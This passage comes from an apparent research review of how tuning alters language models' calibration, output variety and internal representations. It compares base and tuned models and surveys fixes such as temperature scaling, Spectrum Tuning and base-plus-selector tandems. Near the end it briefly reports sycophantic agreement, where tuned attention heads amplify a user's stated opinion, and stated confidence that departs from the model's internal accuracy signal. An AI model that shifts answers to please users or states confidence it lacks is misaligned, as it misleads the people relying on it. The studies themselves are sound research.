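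When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, the models chose "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time. The real figures for Democrats were 33% and 12%. Sharpening keeps answers ranked in the same order, so it couldn't have turned the real distribution into this one. The models appear to have used a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. The error shrank greatly when the prompt included real answer distributions for similar questions. The study didn't include base models, so the stereotype could have come from pretraining.

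Someone could separate the two explanations using the Pew data. Sharpening widens the difference between two groups when their majorities disagree, but can narrow it when they agree. If 80% of one group and 70% of another agree with a statement, an exponent of 2.5 changes these to 97% and 89%, reducing the gap from 10 points to 8. Caricaturing each group could widen the gap in both cases. The published ratios average over all the questions, so they would need to be calculated separately for questions where the two groups share a majority answer and questions where they don't.

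Another useful test would be to give tuned models the bare interview transcript that the base models received. If their answers then matched the survey as well as the base models' did, the weights would still encode the wider distribution, and the assistant format would be narrowing the answers. If the answers stayed narrow, tuning must have changed the models' predictions outside that format too.

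Testing intermediate versions of Olmo 3 7B would help show which training stage causes the loss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. In the reasoning version, SFT on the output of two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety. In the ordinary assistant, SFT on broader data removed 38%, and DPO removed another 23 percentage points. Versions trained from the base model using only reinforcement learning on checkable answers kept 93%. Because these versions never trained on example assistant replies, their answers to the Pew questions would show whether reinforcement learning alone harms emulation.

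### Old opinions and missing base models

The Pew comparison uses one survey about economic inequality from September 2019, while the models trained on text that runs to 2024 or 2025. Some of their apparent errors may reflect real changes in opinion, although this affects both models in a pair. Economic opinions in the United States also divide sharply by party, which may make the differences between groups unusually easy for the models to reproduce.

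A larger gap is that the comparison includes no frontier base models. Its biggest pair has 32 billion parameters. Recent tuned models still underestimate how much people vary. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on economic games, personality surveys and related predictions. The standard deviation of the predictions was 53% of the human figure for Claude Opus 5, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 93% for Centaur, a Llama model further trained on psychology experiments.

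Part of that shortfall is not an error, because many of the tasks ask for a prediction about one person, and the most accurate guesses about individuals vary less than the people do. Claude Opus 5 predicted the average response more accurately than Centaur, despite its narrower spread. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest estimation error of any model tested on the Pew questions, with a TVD of 0.142. Outside researchers don't have access to its base model, so they can't tell how much of that accuracy came from tuning, or how much ability at emulation the model lost.

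## Ways of restoring or keeping the distribution

Tuned models often fail to produce distributions that they can describe. The effort needed to repair their probabilities suggests how much information tuning removed. If adjusting a single number is enough, the tuned model must still contain nearly all the information in the base model. If the repair takes thousands of training examples, the information may be gone, or it may be intact but hard to access. Repairs by training are also harder to interpret, because training can add information the model never had.

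### One temperature for everything

The most encouraging result comes from an early Anthropic paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which found that adjusting the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration on three evaluations. The same temperature worked on all three, which suggests that tuning had mostly sharpened the original distribution. The paper mentions a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model sampled at a lower temperature.

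The researchers described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix. Later results support this warning. Adjusting the temperature barely helped Llama 3 70B on the surveys that Meister and colleagues used, and the tuned models that West and Potts tested still favoured the number 7 after their temperature was adjusted.

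A temperature has limited power because it can't change the order of the candidates. Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives each token a score z, and at temperature T the scores determine the ratio of any two probabilities:

log(p₁ / p₂) = (z₁ − z₂) / T

Since T is positive, the right-hand side never changes sign. Raising T brings the two probabilities closer together, but the more likely token stays more likely. If tuning has reversed the order of two continuations, raising the temperature can make their probabilities nearly equal but can't restore the original order.

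On questions with two possible answers, using the same temperature for every question also leaves their ranking by the model's confidence unchanged. It can lower the model's confidence overall, but it can't make that confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong.

### A temperature for each token

The temperature can also vary from token to token. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a layer to a tuned model that computes the next token's temperature from the model's last internal state. They trained the layer on GPT-4's responses to general instructions, then tested it on exam and trivia questions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the models.

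| Model and questions | Uncorrected | One temperature | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

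The single temperature did much worse here than in the Anthropic experiment, perhaps partly because Xie, Chen and colleagues fitted it to every token of the GPT-4 responses, and few of those tokens are part of an answer or a fact. A temperature that suits ordinary connecting words can be far too low for the letter of an exam answer. So the weak results in the middle column don't prove that tuning did more than sharpen these models' distributions.

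The gains in the last column are large, but much of the improvement comes from lowering confidence on all answers. Llama 2 7B Chat gets 47.4% of the MMLU questions right. If its confidence were always 47.4%, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.249. With a temperature for each token, its Brier score is 0.227, only a little better. On TruthfulQA its score is 0.264, which is worse than the 0.218 that constant confidence would give. Qwen 7B Chat does better on MMLU, scoring 0.190 against 0.245 for constant confidence, so there the varying temperatures help separate right answers from wrong ones.

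The training loss has an adjustable weight that controls how strongly it lowers confidence. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.6 cut the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113. The researchers chose 0.5 because higher values began to hurt results on TriviaQA, so their choice was based partly on the tests.

This method also isn't designed to restore the text distribution. When the model's top token matches the example response, the loss pushes that token's probability up. When it doesn't match, the loss pushes the probabilities towards an even spread over the vocabulary, regardless of which token the response contained. This makes confidence in the top token better calibrated but doesn't change the order that tuning gave the other tokens.

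### Retraining a tuned model

Changing the order requires training. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter for each of 12 tuned models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Every training prompt was a request for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. They trained on 24 families of distributions and kept another 12 for testing.

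The researchers compared two variants. The soft-target variant computes the correct probability of every possible next token and uses these probabilities as training targets. For example, if the numbers 10, 12, 25 and 31 are equally likely and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 half the time, and 2 or 3 a quarter of the time each. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 or 2 with equal probability. The hard-target variant draws numbers from the distribution and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. Both train the model towards the same probabilities, but a single draw carries less information than the full set of targets, so the hard-target models received about ten times as many updates (1,988 against 189). When both variants received the same number of updates, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between them.

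On the unseen families, both variants typically cut the distance between the models' numbers and the target distribution by a factor of two to four. Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat both retrained versions only for the smallest Qwen model.

Training on numbers also changed how the models answered in words. On 102 requests for random items such as a city, an animal or a food, 5.8% of the original Gemma 3 27B's answers were distinct, compared with 40.1% after soft-target training and 30.0% after hard-target training. Eight of the 12 models gave clearly more varied answers after both kinds of training, while the two Llama models and the smallest Qwen became more repetitive. This part of the experiment measures variety rather than calibration, because there is no agreed distribution for "a random city".

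Perplexity on ordinary text stayed level or fell in 11 of the 12 models with soft targets and in 10 with hard targets. For most models the change was small, but Gemma 3 12B's perplexity fell from 56.6 to 36.3 with soft targets. Training on random numbers had improved some models' predictions of web pages and books, which Baldelli and colleagues take as evidence that it did more than flatten the models' probabilities. But modest flattening would also lower an overconfident model's perplexity on human text, as raising the temperature does. The baseline was also the tuned models before retraining, so the comparison can't show how much of the base models' predictive ability was restored.

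For 8 of the 12 models, the original scored higher than both retrained versions on a combined measure of five short ability tests. Three of the four models that gained were among the largest. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 0.463 to 0.332 when retrained with soft targets. The most consistent losses were on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers, with no reasoning before them, pushed the models towards short answers. If so, a more varied training recipe might avoid the losses.

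Calibration error fell much more in a study of a narrower task. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) asked tuned Ministral 3 models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given between 3 and 72 of that reader's earlier reactions. They then gave the models one pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 57,185 such reactions and tested them on readers absent from the training data.

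| Ministral 3 8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.536 | 0.758 |
| ECE | 0.2004 | 0.0056 |
| AUROC | 0.587 | 0.825 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.720 | 0.662 |

The ECE is close to zero, as expected after training with a proper loss on plenty of data from the same source. Before training, the model did worse than a rule that always predicts "like", which would be right about 61% of the time. Changing the temperature cannot change the AUROC when there are only two answers, so the rise from 0.587 to 0.825 reflects better predictions of who likes what. The model probably learned most of this from the new data, so the result is not evidence that it recovered a lost ability. Schwager and colleagues did not compare it with a base model, and they tested it only on the task it was trained for.

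### Tuning that keeps the distribution

Developers could also tune a model differently from the start instead of repairing it afterwards. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) first measures how the usual tuning affects models on tasks with no single right answer. Its task collection, Spectrum Suite, contains more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources, including people's film ratings, survey answers, baby names and draws from random distributions. In a typical test, the prompt contains several of one person's answers and the model has to predict the next. To do this well, the model has to base its prediction on those examples instead of its prior expectations.

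Researchers compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, two of which involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer. On tasks with free-text answers, the tuned model had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and a lower loss in 2. Unsuitable prompts are unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers tried three prompts on each tuned model and kept the best result.

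On eight benchmarks with correct answers, presented in the same way, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the tuned models could still infer a task from examples, but they had trouble when the examples called for a distribution different from the one they would otherwise produce.

Spectrum Tuning trains the base model with ordinary cross-entropy on sequences that each open with a description of a source, such as a particular person answering a survey. Many outputs from that source follow in random order, each preceded by its question if it has one. Only the outputs count toward the loss. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, and in those the first output is also excluded from the loss, since nothing indicates what it should be. Training makes one pass through the data, which limits memorisation.

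The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so its loss is lowest if it spreads its probability over everything the source might produce. For later outputs, it should update on the ones it has seen. Suppose the source is a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best forecast for heads is 50% before the first flip. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 67%.

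The researchers tested the models on data from sources outside the training set. The table gives the ECE averaged over five multiple-choice tasks.

| Model | Base | Usual tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

Spectrum Tuning gave the best calibration in 9 of the 15 comparisons, the base model in 4, and Meta's tuned Llama in 2. The gains over the base models are small, so the method mostly preserves their calibration. Llama is an exception to the usual pattern because Meta's own tuning improved its average calibration on these tasks.

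Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well the models could match known distributions, such as national survey results, from a description alone. They scored the models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.083 for the base models, 0.228 for the usual tuned models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning.

The models in the main experiment started from base weights, so it shows that tuning can avoid the damage but not that the damage can be reversed. A smaller experiment in the same paper tested reversal by applying Spectrum Tuning to the already tuned models. Their average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for the models trained from base weights. Their loss on free text fell from about 30% above the base models' level to about 5% above it. The test sources were new, so the models can't simply have memorised the right distributions.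 The damage these tests measure was therefore mostly reversible.

This looks more promising than the earlier attempt by Li and colleagues, whose tuned models still trailed their base models after further training on ordinary documents. But Spectrum Suite mostly consists of short outputs with a clear description or examples, whereas predicting a web page or a novel draws on far more of what a base model knows. The remaining 5% may reflect the same problem.

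The researchers also trained base models with the same format and loss on a small set of tasks that have one right answer. The average divergence rose from 0.083 to 0.111, but only to 0.086 with an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data. Cross-entropy alone did not preserve the models' ability to match a distribution; they also needed training examples that vary the way real answers do.

Spectrum Tuning avoids the usual damage to the distribution, but it doesn't produce a good assistant. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses to general requests, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma model scored 5.9, against 6.9 for its base model and 53.8 for Google's tuned version. Sorensen and colleagues think that keeping the distribution and being a good assistant might conflict so much that they require separate models. Measuring the chat ability of the models that went through both kinds of tuning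 would help to settle this.

Developers who want to keep reward-based training can make calibration part of the reward, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A simple way to do this is to have the model state its confidence s, give it one point for a correct answer, and subtract the Brier score of its confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²] = p² − (s − p)²

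The second term is smallest when the stated confidence s equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, so accurate confidence gets the highest reward. The first term rises with p, so the model still does best to give its most likely answer. When p is 0.7, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating 100% gives 0.40.

This keeps the stated confidence accurate but leaves the distribution of answers as narrow as before. If A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, the best policy is to answer A every time and add "70%". A user learns how uncertain the model is, but a hundred samples would contain no B, which someone simulating a population would need.

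### One model proposes and another selects

The last approach leaves the tuned model unchanged and takes the distribution from a base model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* describes *tandem models*, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a tuned model chooses one. The tuned model must copy its choice word for word, so it can't rewrite the reply in an assistant's style. The aim is to keep the base model's variety while removing replies that drift off topic or no longer fit what the speaker wanted.

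Selection changes the distribution even though the tuned model writes nothing. Suppose 30% of the base model's replies are polite, in line with real people, and the selector always prefers a polite one. With eight candidates, the chance that at least one is polite is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so the output is polite 94% of the time. More generally, let p(u) be the base model's probability for a reply u, and F(u) the share of its replies that score lower. If the selector takes the highest-scoring of N candidates, each reply is individually rare and there are no ties, then the new probability is roughly

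p′(u) = N × F(u)^(N − 1) × p(u)

When a selector picks the best of N = 8 replies sampled from the base model, the highest-scoring replies become eight times as likely as they were under the base model, and one in the middle of the ranking becomes a sixteenth as likely. No reply can become more than N times as likely, however the selector scores the replies. The divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.2 nats for a whole message when N is 8. Reward training without a penalty has no such limit. The limit helps explain why a tandem of base model and selector can keep much of the base model's variety.

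A rule that changes the distribution less is to take the first candidate that meets fixed criteria, as one of the two versions in the paper does. If the selector judges each candidate independently of the others, the acceptable replies keep their relative probabilities and only the unacceptable ones are removed. If 10% of a base model's replies are nonsense that no person would write, removing them brings the distribution closer to the human one. But the rule distorts the distribution if the selector rejects replies that people do write, such as rude or confused ones.

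In practice the balance was favourable. On Reddit and two sets of chats with assistants, the tandem's MAUVE scores for similarity to human messages were nearly the same as the base models'. On the restaurant and hotel bookings in MultiWOZ, the tandem was closer to human users than base or tuned models alone. Its mix of speech acts diverged from that of human users by 0.088, compared with 0.175 to 0.181 for the larger base models and 0.119 to 0.195 for their tuned versions. Over sequences of three turns its lead was proportionally smaller, with a divergence of 0.280 against 0.325 for the best base model and 0.321 for the best tuned one.

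Kang and colleagues are also exploring a probabilistic selector, which would use a tuned model's ability to estimate a distribution to help produce one. If a simulated student's reply relies on some fact, the selector would estimate how likely a person with that background is to know it, and accept the reply with that probability. With accurate estimates, the fact would turn up about as often as it does among real students.

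The base model supplies all the text in the tandem, so the tandem's success is no evidence that the tuned model can still generate the human distribution. It does suggest that the tuned model can recognise a plausible human reply, even though it seldom writes one when prompted to play the user. The method also requires access to a base model.

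## What calibration does and does not show about internal representations

If a tuned model can recognise replies that it seldom writes, its output probabilities don't fully show what the network represents. People still take good calibration as a sign of a good internal model and poor calibration as a sign of a damaged one.

### Good predictions without a good map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that predicts well must also have an accurate internal model. They used the street map of Manhattan because it allowed them to check the networks against an exact right answer. They converted taxi rides into lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination, and trained networks to predict the next move. The networks were not given the map, which has 4,580 intersections. One network trained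 on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was nearly always a legal move, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection from their internal activity. The network trained on shortest routes found a true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

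Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same moves are possible after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations. The table shows how often the networks did so. The last column gives the share of valid journeys when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

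| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations allowed | Valid journeys with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Some of these failures are unsurprising, since a network trained only on shortest routes has no practice at recovering from a wrong turn. The comparison of continuations also depends on a threshold, because a move counts as allowed only if its probability is above 1%. Results can be sensitive to this threshold, so *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test without one.

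The random-walk network handled these detours easily, but it still treated half of the matching pairs as different. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, and some streets on that map ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

Large language models showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in the test when the clues fixed where all three people sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21% of the time.

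These tests concern which moves are possible, not how probable they are, but another example in the paper shows the problem for calibration. In a variant of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Suppose a model has no information about the board and gives each column a probability of one in seven at every move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, all the model's moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. The model is also perfectly calibrated over any complete game, because every column fills up and so receives exactly one seventh of the moves.

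Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model correctly identifies the legal moves in every possible position, it has recovered the full rules. Being right in nearly every position doesn't guarantee this, because the positions that reveal a missing rule may be very rare. Calibration is an even weaker test, because it averages over positions.

### What a calibrated model must contain

Good calibration does show that a model carries information about its own uncertainty, provided its confidence varies from question to question. Let c be the confidence of a perfectly calibrated model and a its overall accuracy. Its Brier score is then

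a(1 − a) − Var(c)

The first term is the score of a model that always reports its overall accuracy, and the variance is the improvement on that score. Suppose a model is 90% confident on half the questions and 50% confident on the rest, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. Its Brier score is 0.17, against 0.21 for a model that always reports 70%. To score better, the network must distinguish the easier questions from the harder ones, though it might do so using a cue as shallow as how rare a name is. This fits the adapter test of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which the well-calibrated models were those that could predict their own answers.

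In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested whether the activations of the base version of Qwen2.5 7B contain information about how accurately it will answer a question. They had the model answer each question 50 times, then trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. On unseen questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated in words, and the two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. So even a base model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to the information in its activations.

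A model's level of confidence can also change separately from how much that confidence reveals about whether its output is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that tuning made DeepSeekCoder more certain about programs that failed, but also made its uncertainty slightly better at separating failing programs from working ones. The AUROC after tuning was still about 0.57, barely above chance.

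### What a probe can establish

To see whether tuning damages a network's representations, researchers compare base and tuned models internally. At every layer, the network turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, its internal state. To build a truth probe, a researcher records these states for many true and false statements, then looks for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest choice is the difference between their averages:

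t = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

Here h is the internal state at a chosen layer and token. The probe assigns a new statement the probability σ(h · t) of being true, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A successful probe shows that information is available, but the network may not use it. In Laubrock's study, probes on six base models and their tuned versions could tell human-written German texts from AI-generated ones, but the models' own answers were mostly close to chance or worse. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated short chat messages at least as well as the probes did. Much of what the probes found was therefore already in the words, so their success is weak evidence of what the network had computed. Li and colleagues' probes for future tokens have the same weakness.

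Interventions provide stronger evidence. If changing the internal state along the probe's direction changes the answer, later parts of the network must respond to that direction.

### Facts and truth in matched pairs

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used probes and interventions to compare the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with the developers' final versions.

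They first asked where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its internal state at one layer and token with the state from a true statement about Paris. If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that location mattered for the fact. They repeated the swap at every location and averaged the results over many statements.

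The resulting maps of base and tuned Llama models correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. One of these sets came from the tuning data, so the result is not limited to facts that tuning never touched. But the correlations can miss smaller changes, because Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero. Some individual locations also differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

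States moved from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but states moved the other way often failed. Tuning seems to have kept the base model's way of representing facts and added new ones.

The direction for truth also persisted after tuning. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the base Llama model classified the tuned model's internal states about as accurately as a probe trained on the tuned model itself. The accuracies differed by less than four percentage points either way. Adding the base model's truth direction to the tuned model's states also changed its answers about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own direction.

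Removing the final Llama model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut them only to 95%. The method can therefore detect change between the two models, so the similarity in their truth directions is unlikely to be an artefact of comparing related networks. However, that similarity concerns short statements with clear answers, and a single true-or-false distinction is much simpler than a distribution over every possible next word.

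Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, extended the truth-probe approach to larger models. They trained probes on 12 tuned models of 3 to 72 billion parameters to classify statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither. They counted a statement as a belief if the probe classified it as true. To measure a belief's stability, they placed before it, one at a time, every other statement that the probe did not classify as false, in the form "Given x, P". Stability is the share of these cases in which the probe's probability for the belief stays above a threshold.

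The probability of a statement on its own typically predicted less than half of the variation in stability. Two beliefs can therefore look equally strong but differ in how well they hold up alongside other information, and a calibration test would not show this.

Dies and colleagues found similar main probe results when they repeated the tests on the base versions of the models. Among beliefs that both the base and tuned versions held, average stability was higher after tuning in 28 of 36 comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that tuning generally damages the models' factual representations. But Dies and colleagues trained separate probes for each model, so their results show only that both versions carry the information. The transfer tests of Du and colleagues are better evidence on whether both versions represent it in the same way.

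The link to behaviour is weaker. In 30 of 36 tests on the tuned models, less stable beliefs shifted more on average when a user challenged them, but the effect was statistically clear in only 11. The effect was usually smaller in the base models, which may have been at a disadvantage because they had to follow the challenges in a plain transcript without any training in conversation.

### The Assistant among other characters

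A text model also has to represent many kinds of writer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three tuned models as they played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. This activity differed between roles mainly along a scale from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant was near the professional end. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the Assistant the *assistant axis*.

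The roles differed in nearly the same ways in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. But Lu and colleagues had the base model read responses that the tuned model had written, so some of the similarity may come from the text. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, they took the axis from tuned models and pushed the internal states of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along it. When completing "My job is to", the base models then described therapists and consultants more often and religious purposes less often. The Assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human types that the base model already represented.

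Pushing the tuned models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt other identities. One model, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Long conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI also moved the models away from the Assistant, without any intervention. Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning only loosely ties a model to the Assistant.

These results make it unlikely that tuning erases the other characters. They don't show that the tuned model still gives each character the right probability, which predicting text requires. A network could have a usable representation of a bored teenager and still greatly underestimate the probability that one will write the next message.

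*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise finds that tuning changes the strength of existing mechanisms. It examines attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which move information between tokens. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed, while the ten strongest heads that carry a user's stated opinion had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. That figure exaggerates the increase because the ten were chosen for their strength after tuning. Across all the opinion-carrying heads, the increase was closer to a third. An answer can therefore change because the user's opinion has more influence, even if the model has not lost the fact.

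### Where the extra confidence comes from

If the model's representations of facts and truth survive tuning, something else must make tuned models overconfident. Du and colleagues tested whether *entropy neurons* could be the cause. These neurons in the last layer raise or lower the model's certainty without changing how it ranks possible next tokens, much as temperature does. The base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so they concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared the neurons' weights rather than their activity, and the same neurons could be more active after tuning, so the cause of the overconfidence is still unknown.

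Laubrock varied the base rate stated in the prompt, giving the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Base models shifted by less than this, and most tuned models shifted by more. Tuning could have produced this overreaction by multiplying the log-odds, as a lower temperature does, but other changes could also produce it.

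Calibration can also improve without much internal change. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence more accurately. Calibration improved greatly, but the network arranged its inputs in nearly the same way before and after training, with a similarity score close to the maximum of 1 in every layer. The score can miss small changes that matter, but the result suggests the model mostly learned to make better use of information it already had.

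Miao and Ungar similarly conclude that tuned models still have the signal for accuracy but fail to express it. They took the direction for stated confidence from base models and applied it to the tuned versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this could lower the average stated confidence from 88% to 11% or raise it to 96%. But they had found with their own probes that this direction is almost unrelated to accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that tuning preserves a way to control stated confidence, but not that it preserves the information that should determine that confidence.

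*BaseCal* (2026) comes closer to testing that information, because it recovers better-calibrated confidence from a tuned model's internal states using signals from its base model. This evidence is only suggestive, since a learned correction may itself supply some of the improvement. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also reports an ownership bias, which shows that stated confidence depends on more than the model's information about the answer.

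### Plausible and implausible sentences

Researchers can also test a model without a probe, by comparing the probabilities it gives to whole sentences. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared base and tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. Each test item was a pair of similar sentences, and a model passed if it gave the more plausible one a higher total probability. Sharpening the sentence probabilities would keep their order, so it can't affect the score.

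| Implausible version of the sentence | Mistral, base → tuned | Falcon, base → tuned | MPT, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy tutored the nanny" | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| "The laptop bought the teacher" | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| "The actor won the battle" | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.93 |

Most of the differences are small, and only three are statistically significant, two of them in favour of the base model. The largest loss is Mistral's on the hardest pairs, in which two people swap roles. Across the three models, much of the loss comes from sentences in the active voice. The passive versions describe the same events, so the loss probably reflects a change in how the models respond to wording more than lost knowledge about such events.

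Kauf and colleagues also asked the models directly which sentence was more plausible. On the role-swapping pairs, the base Mistral model chose correctly 63% of the time and the tuned one 84%, even though the tuned model's sentence probabilities had become less accurate. Taken alone, the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether tuning improved the model's knowledge of events.

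Laubrock's experiment on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", helps explain how this can happen. Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and tuning corrected their answers. A base model's poor answers are therefore no better evidence of missing information than a tuned model's poor calibration. Tuning also changed how the earlier layers represented the statement itself, and these changes contributed to the improvement, strongly in one of the four models where Laubrock traced it.

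### The experiment that would test text prediction directly

Overconfident outputs are therefore weak evidence that tuning has damaged a model's representations of facts, truth or characters. But none of these studies tests whether a tuned model's internal states still contain the base model's predictions about ordinary text.

*Model stitching* could test this. A researcher would take the base and tuned versions of a model such as OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released a version from each stage of tuning, and give them recent human documents without a chat template. In the stitched model, the tuned version would process the text up to a chosen layer, and the base version's remaining layers would turn the resulting states into next-token probabilities. The researcher would then compare the stitched model's cross-entropy and calibration with those of the two original models, repeating the comparison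 as the join moves from the first layer to the last.

If the hybrid predicted nearly as well as the base model even with the join close to the output, the tuned network must preserve the forecast through most of its layers and distort it only in the last few. Good predictions with an early join would be weaker evidence, because the base layers could rebuild the forecast from the text. If predictions got worse as soon as the hybrid included a few tuned layers, tuning would have changed how even the early layers process text. Unlike probing or further training, stitching trains nothing, so good predictions would have to come from what the two models already contain.

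Laubrock has already used the technique on authorship judgements and traced the effect of tuning to the early layers in two models. A hybrid could also perform poorly because its two halves are incompatible, so Laubrock ran the same hybrids on factual statements that both original models judged equally well. An experiment on text prediction would need a similar control. Repeating the experiment inside the chat template would show whether the forecast persists there too, or only when the model reads an ordinary document.
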